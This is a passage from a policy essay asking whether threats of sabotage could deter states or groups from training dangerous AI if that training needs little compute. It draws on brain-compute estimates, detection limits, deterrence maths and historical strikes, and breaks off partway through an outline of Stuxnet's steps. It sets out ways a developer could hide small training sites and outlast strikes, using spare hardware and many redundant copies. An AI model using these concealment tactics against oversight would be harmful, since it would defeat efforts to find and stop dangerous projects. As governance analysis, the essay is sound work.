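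The past may also be a poor guide to how little compute researchers could manage with if they tried. Compute budgets were growing quickly throughout this period, so the most valuable ideas were those that made good use of more compute. A state cut off from large data centers would look for ideas that work with less.

A state might be able to reduce the computing power it needs by stealing more efficient training methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computing power needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61 times between developers, whereas the improvements that all developers share had reduced it by a factor of only 7.5. A state that obtained the best company's methods could therefore skip several years of public progress.

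#### Starting from a published model

A developer can avoid most of the training by starting with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Further training can then improve a model a lot for little money. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single improvement made after the main training run usually helps as much as multiplying the original compute by 5 to 30. Early efforts to train models in step-by-step reasoning helped about as much as 10 times the compute on some science and mathematics tests, though the resulting models also cost more to run. Another method, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

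Distillation mostly transfers abilities that the larger model already has. A group with few chips could use it to come close to the best model it can access, but would need something else to surpass that model. The danger from distillation therefore depends mainly on what other developers have released. For this reason, Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, even if it is harmless when released.

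### A new method that needs little compute from the start

The most extreme possibility is that large language models (LLMs) are an inefficient way to build intelligence. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that somebody will eventually find a much better way, and that AI built that way will go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for growing the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Humans have used this one design to invent farming, physics and computers, although evolution could not have prepared them for any of those. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet found. He thinks LLMs lack it and make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

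He expects that the new method could train a human-level system from scratch on about one gaming GPU, using at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. In practice, he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s. This fits his other figures, since ten H100s running at 40% of top speed would do a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation in about two months. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. He puts the arrival of the new method 5 to 25 years away, but admits that nobody really knows.

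Byrnes also expected LLMs to remain useful tools and never become autonomous researchers. But the argument for a method that needs less computing power doesn't depend on that prediction. If LLMs are good at research, they might help someone find the method sooner.

#### What the brain implies about training compute

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power in several ways. One method multiplied the number of signals that pass between neurons each second (about 10^13 to 10^15) by the number of operations it might take to reproduce the effect of each signal (1 to 100), which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second, the speed of one H100, would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain.

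Suppose that a person needs 30 years of learning to become a capable scientist. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain performing 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 operations in that time. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so about 75 of them could do the same amount of computation in one year. With servers and cooling, they would draw around 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as 80 American homes, while the largest planned training runs need a gigawatt or more.

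The result changes in proportion to the estimate of the brain's speed:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Operations in 30 years | H100s needed for one year | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1 | 1 kilowatt |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 8 | 10 kilowatts |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 75 | 100 kilowatts |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 750 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 7,500 | 10 megawatts |

The hardware needed ranges from equipment that fits under a desk to a dedicated data center that is small by current standards.

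Byrnes favors the lower half of the range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued that 10^14 FLOP per second is probably more than enough, partly because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not have to simulate neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is vastly faster to do directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it does the multiplication. The principle is right, but he doesn't justify his estimate that skipping the simulation reduces the computing power needed by perhaps a factor of 100.

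#### Why this is not a proof

The calculation shows that a very capable learner can exist with little computing power, but not that anyone can build one.

Evolution selected the structure and drives of the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the calculation leaves out that search. If AI developers had to repeat even a small part of it by trial and error, they could need far more than 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes replies that the brain's design involves a limited amount of fine-tuning, and that a small team could reproduce what matters with some experimentation. The small size of the genome gives his view some support, since it limits how much information about the design the genome can hold, but even a short program can be extremely hard to find.

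Nobody knows the brain's algorithm. Byrnes says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that none has produced a useful simulation. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs in 30 years, and the largest training runs since then have taken hundreds of times as many as that brain. If Byrnes is right, AI companies already have enough computing power and lack only the algorithm.

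The calculation also assumes that a developer can compress 30 years of experience into one year by running many chips in parallel. This works for LLMs, which learn from a fixed collection of text, but it might work less well for a system that has to learn by acting and seeing what happens. The result would be a single mind with roughly the ability of a human adult, which may not be dangerous until its owner has enough compute to run many copies or improve it further.

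### Would finding the method take large experiments?

The figure of 10^24 FLOP covers one successful run and excludes the failed runs before it. If a team needed 100 full-scale attempts, its total would rise to 10^26 FLOP, which would require 7,500 H100s running for a year.

There is some evidence that AI research needs large experiments. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas work only at large scale. Epoch AI thinks that training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time, even though the technique later became very important. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large models better. Researchers without much compute would discard such methods. If most important ideas are like this, limits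 on compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as training.

The top comment under *Foom & Doom 1* applies a similar argument to Byrnes's new paradigm. The first working version would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, and people would run it on the biggest clusters available because it would first be useful there. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. LLMs are a precedent, since their central idea would fit in a 30-page guide but took many years of work to develop into current models.

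Byrnes answered in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that if the new method needs very little compute, researchers can test ideas much faster than they can with LLMs. He also disputes that LLMs improved through a long series of discoveries. He thinks researchers have improved the efficiency of the core learning algorithm less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the later correction to the balance of model size and data. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and most of the rest to better data and engineering. He thinks researchers get close to the best version of an idea quite quickly, so a new paradigm would not stay inefficient for long.

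The point that experiments need little computing power applies once researchers have a version that works on small hardware. It matters much less before then, because an early version that only works at large scale would still need large experiments. The main disagreement is over how quickly the early version would improve, and one case study of LLMs isn't enough to settle it. The commenter's account seems more likely for a method that develops from current AI, and Byrnes's for one that comes from neuroscience or from a small group working on toy problems.

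The need for experiments also hinders only groups that have to discover the method themselves. Once one group has found it, anyone who obtains the recipe can skip the failed attempts and do only the final training run. A superpower could use 10^27 FLOP to find a method that trains a dangerous system with 10^24 FLOP, and a rival that learned the method would then need only a thousandth of the computing power the superpower used.

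## Which conditions for deterrence fail when the training site is small?

A government's threat to sabotage a low-compute system will deter the developer only if failure is almost certain, because the developer has little hardware to lose. Failure is far from certain, because the government has to pick out one ordinary building among thousands and the developer can afford spares. Three of MIRI's seven conditions therefore fail: the government can't monitor the red line, credibly stop the project, or threaten a loss that outweighs the developer's gain. The other four weaken or hold only for some developers.

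### How likely does failure have to be?

Let V be what the developer gains if the project succeeds, L what it loses if someone stops it, and q the probability that someone does. Going ahead is then worth (1 − q)V − qL on average. A developer that cares only about this average will hold back only if the result is negative, which happens when

q > V / (V + L)

q has to exceed 95% if V is 20 times L, and 99.9% if V is 1,000 times L. These ratios are illustrations, since nobody knows what superintelligence would be worth to a government. At q = 90%, a developer can expect nine failures for each success, so it should keep trying as long as the gain from one success outweighs the losses from nine failures.

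Cheap hardware makes L smaller. TechSpot reports Epoch AI's estimate that construction costs at Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio have reached $18 billion. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the middle brain-based estimate, would take about 75 H100s a year. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers, those chips would cost $3 million. A government that values success at $360 billion would risk a twentieth of that amount on the large site and less than a hundred-thousandth on the small one.

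That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the developer would also lose time, secrecy and perhaps some staff. But even if these losses bring the total to 120 times the price of the chips, V is still 1,000 times L.

The caution that MIRI expects of some leaders probably helps deterrence less when the training site is small. A cabinet that would hesitate to risk $18 billion has little reason to hesitate over a sum that is tiny compared with a defense budget. It would be cautious only if it feared something worse than losing the project, such as a war.

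### Where would the red line go?

A red line works only if nobody can build the dangerous system without crossing it. Lines drawn around large data centers fail this test when the system needs little compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed international agreements, each of which would prohibit training runs above a limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A dangerous system trained with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP would be under all four limits.

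Governments could set a lower threshold. MIRI's draft agreement would also monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and clusters from about 16 H100s, so a developer with 75 chips would have to break the rules. The first condition can then still hold, but the second becomes much harder to meet because the deterring state has to watch every server room of that size.

Another option is to ban the method itself, whatever hardware it runs on, but this line is harder to communicate. A precise public warning would have to describe the method, which would help anyone who wanted to use it. A vague warning, such as one against "brain-like learning algorithms", would cover a lot of ordinary neuroscience and leave developers unsure what was banned. Governments could exchange the details in private, but that would give the method to any rival that didn't already have it.

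### Finding 75 chips

A large data center is detectable mainly because of the heat it produces. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of around 2,000 square meters. A facility with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

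A program for recognizing data centers in satellite images reportedly found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies presumably have better tools, but sharper images won't help much if the building has no unusual features.

Electricity records have the same limitation. A data center's power use is unusually steady day and night, but a 100-kilowatt customer is one of millions of mid-sized businesses, some of which also run equipment around the clock. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly expect inspections and infrared images to help find hidden clusters, but expect difficulty when developers have strong operational security or spread training over many small sites.

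Sales records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's more optimistic estimate that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would still be about 300,000 chips, enough for 4,000 sites with 75 chips each. The project's own team disagreed about how to model secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes its uncertainty as substantial.

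A developer might not need a hidden site. If 75 H100s can do the training in a year, 7,500 can do it in under four days, and a commercial data center with 100,000 can do it in about six and a half hours, provided that the method runs well on that many chips. The owner could fit the run between ordinary jobs. Foreign intelligence agencies would know where the data center was, but they would have almost no time to notice the run and stop it.

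### Sudden breakthroughs

Observation is a weak point of MAIM even for larger systems. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would watch compute, chips and data centers and miss progress in algorithms, model designs and the efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior officials in Washington when it appeared in January 2025. This is a mild version of the problem, because DeepSeek was a known company that released its model openly.

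Arnold worried that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. He also worried that it might miss a new model design and respond too late. If each side fears that a breakthrough could come faster than its spies can confirm it, each has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. He added that developers would be working at many sites, and that states might spread false information to make their progress look slower than it was.

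He also warned that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. This is a bigger problem when training needs little computing power, because an agency that learns enough about the method to confirm that it works may have learned enough to use it, and its country probably already has the hardware.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that rational states that fail to cooperate will escalate whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

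Abandoning MAIM would not make a secret project any less alarming, but that doesn't show that MAIM would still work. MAIM was supposed to be better than the alternatives because it channels the alarm into limited attacks on AI projects, and a government can't make a limited attack on a project it can't find. A breakthrough that let developers train dangerous AI with little computing power would remove much of the hope of disrupting their projects. It would also make theft more attractive, because a small country could use what it stole.

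Delaney notes that a sudden algorithmic jump would be surprising, given how steady AI progress has been, but that argument would not reassure governments that believe one has already happened.

Arnold points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* briefly considers AI that needs less compute or less centralized hardware, and suggests that AI-assisted verification could handle it in the far future. He objects that such tools don't exist and might arrive too late. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a reader defending MAIM suggested instead that states deliberately keep their projects vulnerable, for example by agreeing to centralize their compute. This could work between two governments that want the standoff to last. But it is an agreement about chips, and anyone who kept back 75 of them could get around it.

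### Hitting the wrong building

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose only one of 10,000 such sites is training a dangerous system, and an intelligence agency has a test that flags a guilty site 95% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time. The test will flag about 100 innocent sites and probably the guilty one, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sites will be guilty.

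Marcum, Davis and colleagues ran a real search of this kind. They trained a neural network to recognize surface-to-air missile sites, and it averaged 98.2% accuracy on Chinese examples. When they applied it to about 19.6 million image tiles from southeastern China, it produced around 9,300 detections, which they had to narrow down with a second program. Missile sites are relatively easy to find because they have a distinctive layout.

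The agency could also require a site to fail three independent tests of the same quality. About 99% of the sites on its final list would then be guilty. But avoiding innocent targets this way lowers q, because the guilty site would fail all three tests only 86% of the time, which is below the 95% that deterrence needs when V is 20 times L.

Three independent tests would also be hard to find, because heat, power use and chip purchases all point to the same thing, a room full of AI chips. A hospital or a startup might have one too, and these signs don't show what the chips are doing, which the agency needs to know. Epoch AI, which maps American data centers from public information, says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it (quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

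A small training site also makes a government less willing to carry out sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted large data centers built far from cities, but a small cluster might occupy one floor of an office block, or a few racks in a building that also serves banks and clinics, where sabotage could harm bystanders. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target can deter the saboteur by threatening retaliation, for example with the American threat to answer a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A government might risk retaliation to destroy a project it was sure about, but it is much less likely to do so for a building with a 1% chance of housing the project.

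Quieter methods such as hacking would be less dangerous than missile strikes, but a small team can disconnect its machines from the internet, and a hacker would then need an insider. *Against racing to AGI* warned that deterrence becomes very unstable once missile strikes are the only option left, and a developer that needs little compute could easily create that situation.

Small sites weaken the will to strike mainly when the evidence is poor or the target country can retaliate hard. If the saboteur is certain it has the right site and the country is weak, bombing one warehouse is easier to justify and to keep limited than destroying an $18 billion industrial site.

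### Copies and spare parts

Once a project is cheap enough, the developer can run several complete copies of it, each with its own chips, data and staff. Any one of them is enough. If the saboteur destroys each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*^N for N copies:

| Complete copies | Survival chance if the saboteur destroys each with probability 90% | Survival chance if the saboteur destroys each with probability 99% |
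|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

These figures are also illustrative, and a 90% chance of destroying each site is a high estimate given how hard the sites are to find. Fifty copies would need 3,750 H100s, which would cost $150 million at the assumed price, less than 1% of what Prometheus has cost. The copies raise L because the developer has more to lose. If V was 1,000 times the loss from one site, it is only 20 times the loss from 50, so the required q falls from 99.9% to 95%. But the actual q, the chance that the saboteur destroys all 50, falls to 0.5%.

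Spreading a single large run over 50 sites gives much less protection than running a complete copy at each site. If the saboteur destroys 45 sites halfway through a year-long run, the other five have a tenth of the original chips, so the remaining six months of work will take about five years unless the owner replaces the lost chips. With complete copies, the five surviving sites would each finish on the original date.

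A small site is also easier to replace. Large data centers can depend on equipment that is hard to replace quickly. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on one component that would have shut down a whole facility for months if it had succeeded. A site with 75 H100s needs about ten standard servers and some commercial air conditioning. The developer could keep a second set in a warehouse and save the model's weights elsewhere every week. A strike would set the developer back by up to a week of training, plus the time needed to install the spares.

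Denial requires the saboteur to stop the project, and destroying one building may no longer do that. The saboteur can still destroy a building, and a shipping container is an easier target than a hardened data center.

### Developers who are not governments

MAIM assumes that a threatened government controls the project. When training needs little computing power, the developer might be a company, a university group or a few wealthy individuals, and their government might not know what they are doing. A foreign government would then be threatening leaders who had not decided to build anything. Those leaders could truthfully deny having a project, and the foreign government could not easily tell whether they were lying.

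The developers might still respond to incentives, but different ones from a state's. Someone working in secret may not hear the threat, or may not believe that a foreign air force will find a rented office. They could worry more about prison. L is small for a state that loses a few million dollars' worth of chips, but much larger for a founder who expects decades in jail.

A cooperative local government could also probably find a private project more easily than a foreign rival could. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring power use requires help from electricity companies and that flying over a site requires access to the airspace. A government has both at home, and its police can enter buildings. Deterrence then depends on whether the government is willing to search, and a rival that can't locate the site can't change that by bombing it.

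### When sabotage could still work

The case against sabotage is weaker if a "small" site is actually fairly large. The highest brain-based estimate is 7,500 H100s running for a year, and a site that size would be close to the 10-megawatt level at which satellites become useful. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above that level. If one site in 1,000 is guilty, about 9% of the sites flagged by the same test would be guilty, and a second independent test would raise this to 90%. Deliberate concealment could worsen these odds. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2025) mention in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a military reactor like those on aircraft carriers could power such a site secretly.

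While only one team knows the method and has a single site, a saboteur doesn't have to worry about copies of the project elsewhere. Sabotage can then prevent the project even if the threat of it doesn't deter the team. If the team valued the prize at 20 times what it would lose in an attack, a 90% chance that sabotage would succeed wouldn't deter it, but the attack would still stop it nine times out of ten. To stop the project permanently, the attacker would also have to keep the method from getting out, and the team may already have saved its notes somewhere else.

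When several groups are working on the same method, delaying the leader postpones the first dangerous system only until the next group finishes. If the runner-up is four months behind, setting the leader back by a year gains only four months. Those months could still matter a lot to a government that is about to conclude an inspection agreement or is urgently securing its power grid, but the government would have to find and stop the runner-up next.

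The most serious objection to the calculation about copies is that they may not be independent. One informant who knows all the addresses could expose 50 sites as easily as one. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as a highly feasible way to detect secret AI work, usable in less than a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because it will flood other channels with disinformation and noise. But Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

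Adding sites therefore makes it more likely that at least one survives sabotage, but also more likely that someone reveals them all. Suppose each site carries a 5% chance that someone there exposes the whole network, in which case the saboteur destroys every site. If nobody talks, the saboteur still destroys each site with probability 90%. The developer's chance of success peaks at about 39%, with ten or eleven sites. With 50 sites it falls to 8%, slightly worse than with one. If the risk of a leak is only 1% per site, the best number is about 23 sites, and the chance of success rises to 72%. A developer that values success at 20 times the loss of all its sites needs only about a 5% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

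## What does the record of attacks on hidden and dispersed weapons programs show?

Nobody is known to have attacked a small AI training site, so any estimate of the chance of finding and destroying one is a guess. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear, chemical and missile programs. These worked best when the attacker knew of one vital building, and worst when the target was hidden, mobile or spread out. Even after a successful strike, the program could be larger and better hidden a few years later.

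*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) compares 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the most important sites were. The attacks that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least support.

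The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

Attackers also choose targets that look manageable. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several plans that governments dropped. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered attacking Chinese nuclear plants with Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons. In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute. China and Pakistan both went on to build nuclear weapons. The 16 attacks leave out hard cases like these, so they probably make sabotage look more effective than it would be against a typical rival. They also have some bias in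 the other direction, because a very successful covert operation might never have become public.

### Osirak: one reactor, then a secret program

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. Israel knew exactly where the reactor was, Iraq had not yet started it up, and the raid went about as well as military planners could hope.

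Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq could have done with the reactor. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Estimates of how much Osirak could have produced ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (the Israelis), and the Iraqis expected about 2. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* argues that Iraq probably would not have come close to building a bomb this way. French technicians worked at the site every day. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive uranium rods, and France could have cut off the fuel supply as soon as anyone noticed.

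After the strike on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their plants, mask the heat they gave off, and build walls that would blow out under bombing and leave the rest standing.

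Using new Iraqi sources, the historian Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Her article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, calls Iraq's effort before the attack "both directionless and disorganized." Ten years after the strike, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

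The strike's defenders have a reasonable reply. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argued that the raid only had to delay Iraq until something else stopped it. That happened in 1991, when Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept sanctions and intrusive inspections. Jeremy Tamsett added that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it still had not mastered by 1991. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had also not solved several weapon design problems by then, so they would not have had a bomb with either material.

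Braut-Hegghammer's view seems the most plausible, because it explains both the technical delay and the much larger program. But the delay helped only because Saddam invaded Kuwait. Reiter cites an estimate by the former inspector David Albright that, without that war, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Modern War Institute describes the Osirak strike as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful operation makes the attacker less secure in the long run.

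The growth of Iraq's hidden program is the more worrying part for a low-compute system. Iraq had to conceal thousands of people and whole factories to try again, while a developer that lost one room of chips would have far less to hide.

### Syria: the best case for a strike

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Syria had hidden it inside a plain, box-shaped building and left it without obvious defenses, but Israel had obtained photographs of the inside. The strike wrecked the reactor before it could operate, and few governments complained. Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning what had been there.

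Syria is not known to have made another serious attempt. Islamic State seized the area around the site in 2014, and Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 without having acquired a bomb. This is strong evidence that a single strike can sometimes be enough, and that disguising a site does not always protect it.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, published in International Security, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is, which may explain why Syria gave up while Iraq expanded. A state in the early stages may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find a foreign supplier willing to help again. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have a career interest in doing so. Programs in between might be rebuilt or abandoned. She offers this as a hypothesis,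 and there are too few cases to support it strongly.

A team that already has a working low-compute method would be closer to the advanced state, because it would know what to do and could buy ordinary hardware. A team still looking for the method would be easier to discourage, but an attacker would have little to bomb and little evidence that the team was dangerous.

### Iraq in 1991: 21 nuclear sites

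The 1991 Gulf War tested what air power could do against the nuclear program that Iraq had hidden after Osirak. The United States and its allies had precision weapons and controlled the sky for weeks, but they lacked a full list of targets.

When the bombing began on January 17, 1991, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites: a uranium mine and the large research complex at Tuwaitha. By the end of February the list included eight nuclear sites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that bombing had destroyed five of them and damaged two. By October, however, United Nations inspectors had found 21 facilities that had been part of Iraq's nuclear program.

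The Iraqis had also moved nuclear fuel and important machinery out of known buildings and into nearby fields. Allied aircraft hit one site that planners didn't know was nuclear, at Ash Sharqat, but only because they suspected that missiles were made there. Dismantling the program took repeated inspections on the ground after Iraq lost the war.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported a similarly encouraging figure from wartime damage assessments, in which 16 of the 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites were listed as destroyed. Such figures cover only known sites, and the inspectors eventually found as many nuclear facilities alone as planners had listed for all three kinds of weapon.

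Iraq's 21 sites depended on one another, so destroying a few important ones could in principle have crippled the whole program. A developer that needs little computing power could run a complete project at each site. If Iraq's program had worked that way, destroying eight sites would have left 13 working.

Inspectors also found around 150,000 chemical munitions, many more than the bombing had destroyed. Iraq had not used any against the coalition, most plausibly because it feared retaliation. If so, the threat of punishment prevented chemical attacks even though the bombing had failed to deny Iraq the weapons.

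### The hunt for mobile Scuds

Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia throughout the war. American planners had hoped to prevent this by hitting the fixed launch sites in western Iraq in the first hours. But Iraq used only mobile launchers, many of which it had hidden months earlier, so the fixed sites served as accidental decoys.

Over 43 days, coalition aircraft carried out roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces and the factories and bases that supported them. About 15% of these were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Aircrews said they had destroyed around 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The US Air Force's official survey of the air war, quoted in Frontline's *weapons*, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most, and possibly all, of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like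 launchers on a sensor. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats that finding and calls the campaign's effectiveness questionable.

According to the survey, crews in strike aircraft saw a missile launch on 42 occasions but located the target well enough to drop weapons on only eight. The launcher could usually reach a hiding place before anyone attacked it.

The hunt probably helped by making the launch crews more cautious. Iraq launched about 35% fewer missiles per week than in its 1988 attacks on Iranian cities, when nobody was hunting the launchers, although it might have fired less often for other reasons. Sabotage might similarly slow a hidden AI team by making it move, work offline or sometimes keep its machines switched off.

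Servers can't drive away like a Scud launcher, so a saboteur who finds them might have months to act instead of minutes. But a Scud launch is visible from many kilometers away, and a training run produces no comparable signal. The Scud hunt is therefore better evidence of the danger of false targets, and of believing one's own damage reports, than of the difficulty of destroying a building.

### Al-Shifa: the wrong building

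On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The Clinton administration said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and was involved in making VX, a nerve agent. The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA source collected near the factory. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to produce VX.

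The case for the strike weakened quickly. American officials had first said that the factory did not sell medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers. They learned who owned it only afterward. The owner sued to recover money the US government had frozen, and in 1999 the government released it without defending its suspicions in court. The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that Clinton and his senior advisers still stood by the decision, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

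False alarms like this one make searches for rare targets difficult. The missiles hit the intended building, but the government was probably wrong about what was inside. Even a correct soil test would not have shown whether the factory made the chemical, stored it or had nothing to do with it.

Records of chip purchases would be weaker evidence still. And Sudan, unlike China or Russia, could do little to the United States in return.

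### The Soviet biological program: hidden among vaccines

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. Some of them also did real pharmaceutical work, which gave the buildings, fermenters and trained biologists an innocent explanation. The wider program employed tens of thousands of people.

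In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an illegal weapons program. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for more than a decade about which explanation was right.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Soviet officials kept denying the program. When American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts gave evasive answers and kept them out of some areas. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, moved to the United States and described it in more detail.

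Nobody attacked these sites, so the case is evidence only about detection. It suggests that outsiders would struggle to find a low-compute project. Tens of thousands of people kept the main facts from foreign governments for about 15 years, despite satellites, intercepted communications and a fatal accident. Compute is even easier to explain away than fermenters, because almost every large organization has some.

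The way the secret came out is more encouraging, because Britain learned more from one insider than from years of remote observation. But a small AI team would have far fewer people who could defect than the Soviet program had.

### Stuxnet: damage without a bomb

The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, is the standard example of successful covert sabotage. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning very fast, and Stuxnet attacked the devices that control the speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe one version of the attack:

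1. The worm reaches the plant's control system, probably on a removable drive, because the system has no internet connection.
2. It checks whether enough devices of particular types are present, and does nothing if they aren't.
3. It orders the motors to speed up for 15 minutes, toward a speed at which the aluminum rotors would fly apart.
4. About 27 days later, it orders them to slow almost to a stop for 50 minutes, then restores the normal speed. It then waits another 27 days and starts again.
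5. Throughout, it switches off the warnings that would tell the operators what was happening.

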